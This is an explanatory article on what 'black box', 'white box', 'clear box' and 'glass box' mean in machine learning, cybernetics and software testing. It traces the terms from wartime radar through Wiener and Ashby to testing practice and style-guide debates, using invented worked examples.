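# "Black box", "white box" and "clear box" as names for opaque and transparent models

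## What do "black box", "white box" and "clear box" mean?

A black box is a system that people describe by its inputs and outputs because its inner workings are hidden, do not matter to them, or are too complex to follow. In machine learning the system is usually a model, which is a procedure that takes in data about a case and returns a prediction, a score or a piece of text. The opposite is called a "white box", "clear box" or "glass box". Reference works mostly list these three terms as synonyms, but two people who call the same model a "white box" can mean quite different things.

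*Why We Need to See Inside AI's Black Box*, a computer scientist's essay in Scientific American, distinguishes three parts of machine learning that people confuse in everyday talk. The algorithm is the set of procedures for finding patterns. The training data are the examples in which it finds them. The model is the result, and it is the part people use. In the essay's example, a model trained on pictures of dogs takes a new picture as input and outputs whether and where the picture shows a dog.

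A model contains numbers called weights, which determine how much each part of the input counts towards the output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on the examples are good enough. A very small model may have three weights, which a person could choose by hand. A neural network, the kind of model behind chatbots, passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic, and a large one has billions of weights.

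An observer who describes a model only from outside records which output each input gave. A long record lets the observer predict the next output, sometimes very well, but it is not enough to determine how the model produces that output. For example, one program might add two whole numbers between 1 and 10, while another looks up the answer in a list of all hundred sums. Their outputs always agree, so an observer who sees only the outputs cannot tell which program is which.

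Dictionaries give several reasons for considering a black box only from the outside. Merriam-Webster's *black box* entry describes a device, usually complicated, whose mechanism is usually "hidden from or mysterious to the user". (The flight recorder is a separate sense of the word.) A doorbell in a locked cabinet is hidden but not mysterious, while most people wouldn't understand a television even with its back off. Dictionary.com's *black box* entry adds a British definition, a unit whose circuitry "need not be known to understand its function". A joint ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary standard for software and systems engineering (2017) covers both not knowing the contents and not needing to know them, describing them as "unknown or irrelevant".

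The same standard defines the opposite, "glass box" or "white box", in a single entry as a system or component whose internal contents or implementation are known. NIST's glossary entry *White Box Testing* lists clear box, glass box and transparent box testing as other names for this method of software testing. According to IEEE's topic page *Glass box*, the term means the same as "white box", which engineers use more often. By these accounts, the terms are interchangeable. None of the sources specifies who must know the contents, or how well.

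### Secret, or too complicated

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defines a black box model as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary, meaning that a company owns it and keeps it secret. A function is a rule that assigns an output to each input. Deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers, tend to be black boxes because they are complicated. Some models are both complicated and proprietary. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) gives nearly the same definition, in which the observer either does not know the model's internals or knows them but no human can interpret them.

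The two halves of the definition refer to separate properties, access and comprehensibility. Access is the permission and technical means to inspect the inside of a system and sometimes to change it. Comprehensibility is how well a given person can follow the way the system turns inputs into outputs.

"Access" and "comprehensibility" are slightly broader terms than Rudin's own. Ownership is only one reason for a lack of access. A government office may keep secret a model that no company owns, and a company may open its proprietary model to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Rudin's "any human" is also a strict standard, since a statistician may understand a formula that is opaque to the borrower whose loan depends on it. So both access and comprehensibility can vary from person to person.

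The usual definition of a black box is something whose inner mechanisms are unknown. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, finds this definition too narrow, because a model also looks opaque when so many elements matter that nobody can follow the computation in a reasonable time. Each step in a neural network is simple arithmetic, but it is hard to follow so many steps and understand their combined effect.

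### A points score, worked by hand

The simplest way to see the two properties come apart is to take a model that anyone can calculate. Rudin describes a type known as a scoring system: a short list of items, each worth a whole number of points, with the total as the output. Physicians have developed hundreds of them. Suppose a lender publishes one with three items (the score is invented for this example):

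- 4 points if the applicant has missed no payment in the past two years
- 2 points if the applicant has held the same job for at least a year
- minus 1 point for each loan application in the past six months

The lender approves anyone with 4 points or more. As a formula the score is

*score* = 4*a* + 2*b* − *c*

where *a* and *b* are 1 for yes and 0 for no, and *c* is the number of applications. The 4, the 2 and the −1 are the model's weights.

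An applicant has missed no payments, has been in the same job for three years, and has applied for three loans in the last six months. Her score is 4 × 1 + 2 × 1 − 3 = 3, and the lender turns her down. Because she has access to the model and can understand it, she can see that one fewer application would have given her 4 points and the loan. If the lender's records include an application she never made, she knows that the error caused the rejection and can tell the lender.

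The German credit agency SCHUFA has introduced a score of this kind, with twelve criteria whose points add up on a scale from 100 to 999. PwC Legal reports that a consumer with no payment disruptions automatically gets 264 points, and that the twelve criteria replaced about 250 data points in the earlier method. SCHUFA therefore both published a formula and simplified the method, making the score easier to understand as well as accessible. SCHUFA says people can now calculate their score from their own data without statistical expertise.

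Some consumers are still unhappy. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), quotes one whose rating fell to merely "good" without any change in their finances to explain it, and who found this neither transparent nor justified. This single complaint concerns a switch between two scores that PwC Legal says are not directly comparable, and it does not show that people cannot do the sum. "Comprehensible" here means only that a person can follow each step of the sum, not that they can tell why an item is worth 264 points rather than 200.

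### The same score in secret, and two language models

If the lender keeps the list to itself, an applicant receives only a refusal. The arithmetic is as easy as before, and she could follow it if she saw it, so the model is comprehensible in form, but she has no access to it.

Rudin's real example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Experts designed it from surveys, without any standard machine learning algorithm. Rudin writes that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be an interpretable model if it were not proprietary, so secrecy alone makes it a black box. This example is less clear-cut than the invented score, because comprehensibility comes in degrees and COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, which are much harder to keep in mind than three. Elsewhere in the same paper, Rudin calls COMPAS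 overly complicated.

A very simple model can also be hard to keep secret. If the lender's website returns the score itself, an outsider who knows the three items and correctly guesses that the score is a plain sum can recover the whole model with four made-up applicants. An applicant with no to both questions and no applications scores 0. Changing only the payment answer gives 4, changing only the job answer gives 2, and adding only one application gives −1. Rudin concludes that a company that wants to protect a simple model has an incentive to make it complicated. The wish to keep a model secret can therefore make it hard to understand, even though secrecy and incomprehensibility are different conditions.

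An open-weight language model is in the reverse position. A language model takes in text and produces text, and "open-weight" means that the developer has put the weights online for anyone to download. A user with suitable hardware can print every number in the file, follow any calculation and change whatever she likes, but she will not learn from reading the numbers why the model answered a question as it did. IEEE's *Closed box* describes deep networks in general as having parameters (another word for weights) that people can inspect without being able to tell what part they played in a particular decision.

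Access to a complicated model is still useful. Rudin points out that if the model is not proprietary, people at least know its form and which variables it uses, and they can try to analyse it part by part. The applicant facing a secret score may not even be able to run test cases on it.

Other language models are available only through an interface, such as a chat window or a paid API, where users send text and get text back. Users cannot inspect the weights, and would understand little of them if they could, so the model is neither accessible nor comprehensible to them. The company's own engineers can inspect the weights, as anyone can with an open-weight model, but they have the same difficulty understanding them.

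| | A person can follow the model | A person cannot readily follow the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The person can inspect it** | Published points score: not a black box | Open-weight language model: a black box because it is too complicated |
| **The person cannot inspect it** | Secret points score: a black box because it is secret | Language model behind an interface: a black box for both reasons |

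"Black box" fits three of the four cells, each for a different reason. Someone who hears only the label cannot tell whether the model's internals are inaccessible or too complex to understand.

How to fix a model's opacity depends on whether the model is secret or too complex to understand. Publishing the secret points score would make it transparent. Publishing the language model behind an interface would make it an open-weight model, which is still a black box in Rudin's sense. Both problems also come up in court. In a decision on credit scores that SAFE Finance Blog discusses, the European Court of Justice protected trade secrets, which concerns access. It also rejected a right to see a complex formula on the ground that consumers could not follow it, which concerns comprehensibility. The second ground would not justify withholding a three-item score, and it is questionable even for complex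 formulas, since a borrower could give the formula to an expert.

The opposite of "black box" also has more than one meaning. When "black box" means secret, a white box is anything open to inspection, including the open-weight language model and the published score. The Scientific American essay uses "glass box" in this sense, for a system whose algorithms, training data and model are all available to anyone, but adds that researchers sometimes describe aspects of even these systems as black box. If "black box" instead means too complex to understand, a white box is anything a person can follow, which includes both points scores, even the secret one. IEEE's page on the glass box contains both uses. It first calls the distinction a matter of access and visibility, and later describes glass box models in machine learning as "intelligible by construction".

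Rudin's full definition yields the strictest opposite. Its two parts are joined by "or", so a model escapes the label only if it is neither secret nor too complicated:

not (secret or incomprehensible) = accessible and comprehensible

The glossary of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: humans at the heart of algorithms* defines a *white-box model* as one that exposes its internal structure in ways that humans can understand. Deep neural networks don't meet this definition, because their billions of weights are meaningless even to experts without special techniques.

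Engineers also use the labels for a third property, prior knowledge. This is what someone knows about the modelled system before fitting the model to any data, such as a physical law that supplies the model's equations.

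## Where did the terms come from?

In 1961 Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), defined a "white box" as a circuit whose structure engineers know in advance because they built it to a plan. The term "black box" dates from around 1940, but electrical engineers had been treating circuits as black boxes since around 1920.

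### Circuits and radar sets

In 1921 the German engineer Franz Breisig described a piece of circuitry by its four terminals alone, two where the signal enters and two where it leaves. If the components are linear, so that doubling the input doubles the output, two equations are enough:

*V*₁ = *aI*₁ + *bI*₂

*V*₂ = *cI*₁ + *dI*₂

*V*₁ and *I*₁ are the voltage and current at the entrance, and *V*₂ and *I*₂ are those at the exit. An engineer can find the numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* by measuring at the terminals. She can then predict how the circuit will behave in any larger apparatus for signals of the same frequency.

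The four numbers don't reveal what the circuit contains. The same is true of simpler circuits with only two terminals. A single 20-ohm resistor, two 10-ohm resistors in series and two 40-ohm resistors in parallel all draw the same current at any given voltage, so nobody can tell them apart by measuring from outside.

Between 1926 and 1941 another German, Wilhelm Cauer, worked on the reverse problem, network synthesis. He started with the input-output relation he wanted and looked for circuits that would produce it. Later writers have called this black-box analysis, but neither Cauer nor Breisig used the phrase.

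The phrase "black box" came into use during the Second World War, when engineers were developing radar. According to the historian of science Peter Galison in *Pragmatism at War*, the hollow copper parts of a radar set posed far more complex problems than earlier work in electrodynamics, and the engineers kept changing the parts to improve performance. By the time anyone understood one part, there would be two different ones on the table. Radio engineers already handled this kind of difficulty by replacing a loudspeaker in their calculations with an "equivalent circuit" that had the same relation of input to output, so they didn't have to calculate how its cardboard vibrates. Galison calls the equivalent circuit a black box, although an engineer could draw every component of it.

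Historians disagree about which physical box the term "black box" comes from. In *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Galison (1994) traces the phrase's popularity to the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, where engineers housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. An engineer who knew what each case did to a signal could connect one to the next.

The media historian Philipp von Hilgers starts his account with a black tin trunk that a British mission under Sir Henry Tizard took to the United States in the autumn of 1940. Brittain (1985) recounts in *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age* that the trunk contained a cavity magnetron, the device that made the Allies' microwave radar possible.

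The two accounts suggest different reasons for calling something a black box. The trunk's contents were a military secret and the reason for the journey, whereas an engineer at the Radiation Laboratory could ignore what was in a case as long as it did its job. Galison's account fits the technical meaning better, because an amplifier, unlike a trunk, has an input and an output. Brittain refers to the mission's "black box", in quotation marks, but he was writing 45 years later, so his wording doesn't establish what people called the trunk in 1940. Both stories may be true, since the mission's magnetron and the laboratory's cases belonged to the same radar programme.

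In the essay *Pask at the Centre* (2023), the British cybernetician Ranulph Glanville makes a third claim, crediting the black box to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who died in 1879. Maxwell may have thought of inferring a hidden mechanism from its effects, but that would not make him the source of the modern phrase.

Wiener also worked on a wartime problem of this kind, designing a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. He could not examine the pilot, so he treated pilot and aircraft as a single system and predicted its next movements statistically from its past ones. Galison argues that this predictor became Wiener's model for the mind and eventually for the universe.

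In a letter of June 1942, Wiener described a branch of engineering in which people specify what an instrument must do between its four terminals before considering what to put in the box. The contents of such a box are unknown because nobody has chosen them yet. Cauer's synthesis follows the same order, as do software engineers when they write a program's specification before its code.

### Ashby's sealed device

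Psychologists soon saw that the idea applied to their work. In 1944 Edwin Boring, an experimental psychologist, wrote to Wiener about modelling mental functions as electrical systems and described the brain as "a mysterious box with binding posts and knobs on it". In January 1951 Wiener visited the Burden Neurological Institute in England. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cybernetician, noted in his journal that Wiener had talked about "the problem of the black box". The problem was how to work out a machine that performs as well as a box with unknown contents, by feeding a signal into the box and observing what comes out.

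Ashby devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to the black box problem. In the preface, he describes it as the case in which an observer cannot directly observe all of a system, and calls this "the so-called Black Box theory", so the name was evidently already in use.

Ashby asks the reader to imagine a sealed device from an alien source. An experimenter can flip its switches and push its buttons, then notice that a sound changes, the case grows warmer or a dial moves. She writes down each action and what followed. Ashby calls this record the protocol, and holds that everything anyone can learn about the box from outside can be found by rearranging the protocol.

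Suppose the device has one button and one lamp. The experimenter presses the button four times, and the lamp goes on, off, on and off. The same input has produced two different outputs, so a rule based only on the current press will fail. The rule that each press reverses the lamp fits the record and lets her predict the fifth press, but it requires the box to retain something from one press to the next. She has learned that the box has a memory, but not whether that memory is a latch, a magnet or something else.

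She can't find out which it is with more presses. Ashby refers to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who showed that indefinitely many different electrical networks can produce any given pattern of external behaviour. The resistors above and the two adding programs in the previous section are small examples of this.

Ashby applied the term to everyday objects as well as strange devices. A child learning to open a door must learn how the handle moves the latch without seeing the mechanism between them. Ashby considered even a bicycle a black box to its rider, who never sees the forces that hold its atoms together. He concluded that all real objects are black boxes. In this broad sense the term doesn't distinguish one object from another, but it is still useful as the name of a method. An engineer can treat a bicycle as a black box for one purpose and take the gears apart for another.

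### Wiener's white box

The chief early definition of "white box" appears in a footnote to the preface that Wiener added to the second edition (1961) of *Cybernetics*, first published in 1948. He defines a black box there as a piece of apparatus, such as a network with two input and two output terminals, that performs a definite operation on the present and past of the input voltage. We do not "necessarily" know anything about the structure that performs it.

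The word "necessarily" makes this a weak condition, because the structure can be either known or unknown. An engineer who knows what is in an amplifier can still treat it as a black box in Wiener's sense.

A white box is a similar network that we have built according to "a definite structural plan for securing a previously determined input-output relation". The definition doesn't include being able to look inside. The builders know the structure because they chose it, so they would still know it if they welded the case shut. Someone who found the case years later, without the plan, would have to start with the terminals, as with any other black box.

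Wiener wanted white boxes as parts for building imitations of black boxes. His method is to feed the same random signal into a black box and several white boxes, each of which performs one simple known operation. He then multiplies each white box's output by the black box's output and averages the product over time. Each average determines how much of the corresponding white box to include in the imitation.

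A small example shows why this works (the numbers are invented). Suppose a black box responds to its present input and the one before it, and each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability. White box A outputs the present input, B outputs the previous input, and C outputs the two multiplied together. There are four equally likely cases:

| Present input | Previous input | Black box output | Output × A | Output × B | Output × C |
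|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −5 | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| | | **Average** | **3** | **0** | **2** |

The averages are the recipe, which is three parts of A, none of B and two parts of C:

*output* = 3 × *present* + 2 × *present* × *previous*

This formula gives 5, 1, −5 and −1 in the four cases, matching the black box. The averages give the right amounts because the product of any two of the three white boxes' outputs averages zero on random input, so a contribution from A doesn't distort the reading for C.

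Wiener's real apparatus had to handle continuous voltages and a longer past. He took his random signal from the shot effect, the irregularity that an electric current has because it consists of separate electrons. A multiplier combined the two outputs, and a condenser, which accumulates charge, averaged the result. The multiplier was the hard part to build because it had to work almost instantly over a wide range of voltages. With a limited number of white boxes, the imitation may be only approximate, but its average squared error is the smallest those boxes allow.

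The white boxes could set their own amounts through feedback. Wiener writes that the combined white box will then come to behave like the black box, although the two may be built in completely different ways. In the example above, the black box might be just a list of four stored answers, while the imitation reproduces every output without containing a list.

A white box of this kind is therefore a substitute for a black box, and its builders can understand it completely without finding out how the original works. The plan provides only its structure, and its amounts come from comparison with the black box, a process that Wiener calls learning.

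In the same footnote, Wiener calls both terms "convenient and figurative expressions of not very well determined usage".

### Boxes and their observers

The historian Elizabeth Petrick's *Building the Black Box* (2020) traces the concept of the black box through the private writings and publications of cyberneticians from the 1950s and 1960s. They took the concept from electronic engineers, who had already described it, and changed it as they carried it from one science to another. It began as an unnamed idea about inputs and outputs, was then used in digital representations of the human brain, and later led to white boxes for replicating black ones. Petrick attributes this variety to the cyberneticians' different aims. If she is right, their original usage can't settle arguments about the terms today, because they meant several things.

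Glanville based the distinction on the observer rather than the box. In *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out* (1982), he considers a box black when an observer does not know what is going on inside it, and white when an observer *believes* that he knows. Belief is a much weaker condition than Wiener's, because an observer who believes he knows the structure may be wrong, whereas a builder who follows a plan has good reason to think he knows it.

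*Pask at the Centre* describes how an observer comes to believe he knows what is inside a black box. He studies how changes in the input lead to changes in the output, deduces a mechanism that would explain them, and assumes the box contains that mechanism. He then tests this assumption by repetition and prediction, much as scientists test a theory. At this point people say the box has become white, although nobody has opened it.

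In *Darkening the Black Box* (2017), Glanville calls this whitening an illusion, because past consistency does not guarantee future consistency. The experimenter with the lamp may confirm her rule with a thousand presses of the button. But if the box contains a counter that locks the lamp after the 1,001st press, her mechanism was wrong all along, and no earlier press could have shown it.

Glanville also holds that the box and its observer together form a new whole, which is a black box to anyone outside it, and that the observer may be a black box to the box. The "two black boxes" in his title are probably best understood as the box and the observer. On this reading, someone who thinks he sees a white box is seeing the two fit each other's behaviour while the inside of each is still hidden from the other.

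The argument is strong against anyone who infers a mechanism from outputs alone, and the Shannon result supports it. It is weaker when someone has the design. A borrower who reads the points score in the previous section can see its rule and does not have to guess it from a run of refusals. Glanville could reply that the borrower has not looked inside the lender's computer and still relies on it to follow the rule tomorrow. That is true, but she can doubt that the computer will follow the rule and still understand the rule perfectly.

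### Software testing

Programmers gave the terms a more practical meaning. Testers derive a black-box test from the specification, which sets out what a program should do, and a white-box test from the program's code. The same program can undergo both, so here the labels describe how the tester chose a test rather than the kind of program.

A program might calculate the lender's score from the previous section, giving 4 points for no missed payments and 2 for a steady job, subtracting 1 for each recent loan application, and approving applicants with 4 points or more. A black-box tester works from these rules. She might enter an applicant with no missed payments, no steady job and no recent applications, and expect approval at exactly 4 points. She would then add one application and expect a refusal.

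Now suppose the programmer has added a line, not in the specification, that treats any number of applications over 20 as a typing error and counts it as zero. An applicant with a clean record, no steady job and 21 applications should score −17, but the program gives her 4 points and approves the loan. A black-box tester could easily never try 21. A white-box tester sees the condition in the code and tries 21, but still needs the specification to know that the loan should not be approved.

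White-box testing has the opposite weakness. If the programmer forgets the question about the applicant's job, a tester can run every line of code without noticing the omission. A black-box tester going down the list will try someone with a clean record, a steady job and two applications. That person should score 4 and get the loan, but the program calculates 2 and rejects the application.

Testers use the term coverage for how much of a program their white-box tests have run. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every instruction at least once. Branch coverage requires them to take both outcomes of every yes-or-no decision, and path coverage requires them to follow every possible route through the program. Three independent decisions in a row give 2³ = 8 routes. Thirty give over a billion, so full access to the code doesn't let a tester check everything the program might do.

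When a programmer rewrites code without changing what it does, black-box tests should still pass, but white-box tests that depend on the old branches may need replacing. In a 2008 textbook on software testing, Paul Ammann and Jeff Offutt consider the division less important than it used to be. Testers now derive tests from many kinds of documents and design models, and what matters to them is how abstract each one is.

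Glenford Myers used the terms "black-box testing" and "white-box testing" in *The Art of Software Testing* in 1979. "Clear box" appears in a 1986 textbook on designing information systems, and by 1990 IEEE's glossary of software engineering listed "glass box" as another name for "white box". Programmers may well have been using these words before they appeared in print. Some testers preferred "glass" or "clear" because white paint hides a box's contents as well as black paint does.

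In the terms of the previous section, Wiener's "white box" is about prior knowledge, because his engineers know the inside of the box from having made it. Testers use the term for access, and call a test "white-box" because the tester has the program's code in front of her, though she often had no part in writing it.

### Mills's clear box

The 1986 textbook made "clear box" a technical term with an exact meaning. Mills, Linger and Hevner, in *Principles of Information Systems Analysis and Design* (1986), were teaching a method for designing business software. Harlan Mills and Richard Linger worked at IBM, and Alan Hevner taught at the University of Maryland. In their method a designer describes the same system in three ways, each more detailed than the last:

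- The *black box* gives the user's view. It maps the whole history of stimuli, meaning everything the system has received so far, to a response.
- The *state machine*, which later texts on the method call a *state box*, adds stored data. It maps the current stimulus and the stored state to a response and a new state.
- The *clear box* gives the designer's view. It sets out the procedure that produces the response and the new state.

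For example, suppose a system receives the numbers 4, 6 and 8 one at a time and returns the running average after each. The black box description maps the history (4, 6, 8) to the response 6, their average. It doesn't specify how the system keeps track of the earlier numbers.

As a state machine it stores two things, the sum so far and the count of numbers received:

| Stimulus | State before (sum, count) | State after (sum, count) | Response |
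|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0, 0) | (4, 1) | 4 |
| 6 | (4, 1) | (10, 2) | 5 |
| 8 | (10, 2) | (18, 3) | 6 |

When the 8 arrives, the machine needs only the sum of 10 and the count of 2, not the earlier numbers, 4 and 6.

The clear box gives the procedure: add the stimulus to the sum, add 1 to the count, divide the sum by the count, and return the result. Designers build larger clear boxes from a few standard patterns, such as doing one step after another, choosing between two steps, or repeating a step.

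A designer can always work out the black box from the clear box, but different clear boxes can have the same black box. Another machine might store the average and the count instead of the sum. With the state (5, 2) and the stimulus 8, it would add a third of the difference between 8 and 5 to the old average, and would also return 6. Shannon's point about electrical networks applies here too, and it helps the designer, who can replace one procedure with a better one without the user noticing any change.

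Mills and colleagues use a slightly harder average in their own example, a product's average monthly sales over the past twelve months. A sum and a count are not enough here, because the system must subtract the oldest figure each month, so their state machine stores all twelve figures.

A clear box is clear only down to a certain level, because its steps may themselves be smaller black boxes. The designer then describes those as state machines and clear boxes in turn, until no step needs further explanation. Glanville would find black boxes inside this clear box too, but they are there because the designer has put off describing them, and she can open each one later.

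The clear box isn't always the most revealing of the three descriptions. Mills and colleagues illustrate this with the US Navy's supply system of the mid-1950s. For each item, the Navy kept *k* months of average demand in stock or on order, based on the past twelve months. For one size of anchor, *k* might be 15. Each month a clerk could subtract the latest demand from the stock, work out the new average, multiply it by *k* and order the difference. Every step was easy to follow, and the averaging seemed to smooth out any unusual month.

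Mills and colleagues turn this procedure into a state machine by algebra. One more substitution removes the stored stock figure and gives the black box, which depends only on the history of demand:

*order* = *D* + *k*(*D* − *D*₁₂) / 12

*D* is this month's demand and *D*₁₂ is the demand in the same month a year ago. Suppose demand for the anchor has long been 100 a month, then jumps to 160 for one month. With *k* = 15, the order for that month is 160 + 15 × 60 / 12 = 235, so the policy magnifies the jump instead of smoothing it. The next month's order falls back to 100. A year after the jump, with demand still at 100, the order drops to 100 − 75 = 25, which current demand doesn't explain.

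According to Mills and colleagues, the analysis led the Navy to radically revise its inventory control. A person could follow each step of the original procedure without expecting the drop a year later, but the drop is easy to see in the black-box formula because last year's demand has a minus sign.

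## Is "clear box" a better name than "white box"?

"Clear box" is the more accurate metaphor, because people can see into a clear box but not a white one. However, "white box" is better known, and anyone who knows "black box" can usually guess what it means. "Clear" can also mean "easy to understand" as well as "see-through", and many systems that people can see into are hard to understand. People also disagree about whether technical writers should use colours in these names at all.

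### A white box is opaque too

Michael Bolton, a software tester, objects in DevelopSense's *What Colour Is Your Box?* that painting a black box white doesn't help anyone see inside it. He calls the white box metaphor "silly" and prefers "glass-box testing". He blames the name on matching bias, psychologists' term for people's tendency to pick out whatever matches the words of a problem instead of working through its logic. White is the opposite of black for most purposes, so in Bolton's view people paired the two colours and forgot that the metaphor was about seeing inside.

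This may well be how testers came to use the name, though Bolton doesn't trace its history. "Clear box" would have been the wrong name for Norbert Wiener's white box, because engineers knew how it worked from having built it to a plan, not from looking inside.

Bret Pettichord, another writer on testing, agrees with Bolton about the picture and says in *Thinking outside the Boxes* that "clear box" would be the logical name. TechTarget's *Unlocking the potential of white box machine learning algorithms* similarly suggests that "glass box AI" and "transparent AI" may be more accurate and easier to understand than "white box AI".

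None of these writers treats the point as very important. Bolton and Pettichord both make it in parentheses, and TechTarget immediately adds that the concept matters most. None of them mentions anyone who took "white box" to mean a sealed box. They show that the term describes the thing it names poorly, which is a smaller fault than misleading people.

TechTarget defines white box AI as having both algorithmic transparency and "human-comprehensibility", so its alternative names may not be more accurate. "Transparent AI" refers only to the transparency. An open-weight language model would count as transparent, since its weights are public, but not as white box AI.

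### Problems that a new name would leave

Pettichord's bigger complaint is that "black box" and "white box" describe the thinking behind a test rather than the test itself, and replacing "white box" with "clear box" would not fix that.

The lender's program from the previous section treats more than 20 recent loan applications as a typing error. One tester reads the code and tries an applicant with 21 applications. Another, who has never seen the code, tries 21 because it seems suspiciously large. They have run the same test, but it is a white-box test for the first tester and a black-box test for the second. A colleague who finds the test a year later can't tell which it was, and calling white-box tests "clear-box" tests wouldn't help her.

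Testers also attach the labels to whole techniques. In boundary value analysis, for example, a tester tries inputs on either side of a limit, where programmers often make mistakes. People usually call this a black-box technique, since the tester can learn from the specification that the lender approves applicants at 4 points and refuses them at 3. But a tester who reads the code will find a second limit at 20 applications and can try values on either side of it. Pettichord asks whether this is grey-box testing, and he finds no way to decide how much a tester must know before black-box testing becomes grey-box testing.

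Pettichord wrote the column after two people studying for a testing certificate asked him for help. Their workbook included a question about which colour of testing goes with unit tests, which check one small piece of a program at a time. Pettichord thinks all of them can. People tend to associate unit tests with white-box testing, but in test-driven development a programmer writes each test before the code that has to pass it, so she can't base the test on the code. He considers the colours useful metaphors but thinks it is dangerous to mistake them for scientific terms.

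Bolton sees limits in his own preferred metaphor, the glass box, because part of a glass box can be a connection to a black one. A tester who reads a program's source code will find calls to libraries, operating systems and services that other people wrote. Suppose the lender's program queries a credit agency for the number of loans an applicant has recently applied for. The tester can see the request and the number that comes back, but not how the agency counts.

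A tester who can read the code may still be unable to tell what the programmer intended, or whether a feature matters to the people who will use it. Bolton counts the minds of programmers and users among the more important black boxes, and he worries that a glass box can lead testers to study the program and forget what it is for.

"Black box" can mislead testers as well. Bolton is rarely cut off from a program's internals. He can usually get the source code by asking, and if he can't, he can examine the compiled program with tools or question the people who wrote it. Working from the outside is mostly a choice for him, and he thinks testers should try to understand both the inside and the outside.

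### Why "white" works anyway

Joe Strazzere (2010) recalls that the interviewer for his first testing job asked whether he knew what black-box testing was. He knew nothing about testing, but he had heard of black boxes, so he described one and guessed how the idea might apply. When he later heard "white box testing", he understood it from the context and from knowing what "black" meant.

He is only one person, but his story shows why people still use "white box" even though a white box is a poor image of transparency. A reader can understand the term as the opposite of "black box" without imagining a box. For such a reader, "clear box" has no advantage, except perhaps that it needs less context.

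However, "white box" relies on its contrast with "black box". Someone who sees "white box" alone may think of something else, such as the unbranded network switches that engineers also call white boxes. TechTarget's article on white box AI links to one on white box networking. "Glass box" and "clear box" are probably easier to understand without "black box" for contrast.

A defender of "white" can also point out that "black" isn't an exact description either. A red steel box is as hard to see into as a black one, and the black boxes on aircraft are orange. People who don't know something are "in the dark", so it is natural to read "black" as darkness and "white" as light, and both names then make sense. "Black box" probably didn't begin that way, if Peter Galison is right about the black-speckled cases in the radar laboratory, but few people who use the phrase now are thinking of radar.

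"Glass" would also fail if a name had to be literally true in every respect. A reader called Jerry replied to Bolton that glass absorbs some kinds of light and distorts what people see through it. He said he had seen lead crystal come out completely black in an X-ray machine. Bolton agreed, and added that lenses use the distortion to help people see better.

Jerry's examples show that a metaphor only has to fit in the respect that matters. For a box with a visible inside, that is whether an ordinary person can look in, and X-rays are irrelevant. People can't see through white paint, so Bolton has a better case against "white" than Jerry has against "glass", even if long use has made up for the fault.

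A drawback of relying on convention is that people can keep adding colours. When a tester asked others online how many coloured boxes there were, the answers Strazzere lists included pink, red and yellow as well as black, white and grey. Grey is easy to guess because it lies between black and white, but pink has no obvious meaning. Names based on visibility are easier to extend. Bolton jokes about frosted or translucent boxes, and most people would have a fair idea of how much they could see through each.

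The most practical argument for "white box" is that the literature uses it. NIST's glossary, for instance, puts its entry under "White Box Testing". A reader who searches only for "clear box testing" will miss much of what engineers have written about it.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because indexers don't always use the same name as authors. The thesaurus of IEEE, the engineers' professional body, includes "Glass box" and "Closed box" among its terms for system analysis and design, though IEEE acknowledges that engineers more often write "white box". A thorough search therefore needs several names. A writer who chooses "clear box" can mention "white box" once so that others can find the work.

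### The argument about colour words

Some organisations advise against "black box" and "white box" for reasons unrelated to whether you can see into a white box. Their advice varies in strength and scope and is easy to misquote.

Google's *Word list*, part of its style guide for developer documentation, advises writers to avoid the terms when they describe testing or monitoring. Monitoring means checking on a program while it is in use. The reason Google gives is clarity, and it offers these replacements:

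| Term to avoid | For testing | For monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| black-box | opaque-box testing | synthetic monitoring |
| white-box | clear-box testing | introspective monitoring |
| gray-box | a description of the method, then "translucent-box testing" if a name is needed | none |

"Synthetic monitoring" and "introspective monitoring", the alternatives to "black-box monitoring" and "white-box monitoring", describe what people do instead of using the box metaphor. In synthetic monitoring, an engineer might have a program submit an invented applicant to a lender's website every five minutes and check that it returns the right score. In introspective monitoring, the engineer would use measurements from inside the lender's system, such as how long each database search takes. Someone who has never heard of either method could guess more about it from these names than from the box terms.

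Google's testing terms, "clear box" and "opaque box", replace both colours. This removes one of the main objections to "clear box", that "clear" isn't the opposite of "black". "Clear" and "opaque" are opposites, so the two terms fit each other as well as "white box" and "black box" did. A writer who adopts "clear box" but keeps "black box" loses that advantage.

Google's advice is also fairly mild. It separates terms that writers should avoid if they can from terms that they shouldn't use at all because they are particularly ambiguous or may be offensive. "Black-box" and "white-box" are in the first group, so writers may use them with caution if they need to. "Blacklist" and "whitelist" are in the second, and for these Google refers writers to its guidance on inclusive language. Google may have had inclusiveness in mind for "black-box" and "white-box" too, but it doesn't call "black box"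 offensive in its word list. The entries also cover only testing and monitoring, so they don't apply to a developer who calls a neural network a black box.

The racial objection appears most directly in Stanford University's *Elimination of Harmful Language Initiative*, a website for the university's IT staff. Stanford put "blackbox" under the heading of institutionalized racism, on the ground that the term gives the colour black negative connotations. It suggested "hidden", "mystery box", "opaque box" or "flight recorder" instead. ("Flight recorder" works only for the device on an aircraft.)

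According to Free Speech Project's *Stanford University shuts down website that aimed to 'eliminate harmful language'* (2023), Stanford's chief information officer described the list as a guide and not a mandate, and the university took the website down on 4 January 2023 after strong criticism. The critics in this account attacked the list as a whole or picked out entries such as "American" and "hip-hip hooray", so the withdrawal is little evidence for or against the entry on "blackbox".

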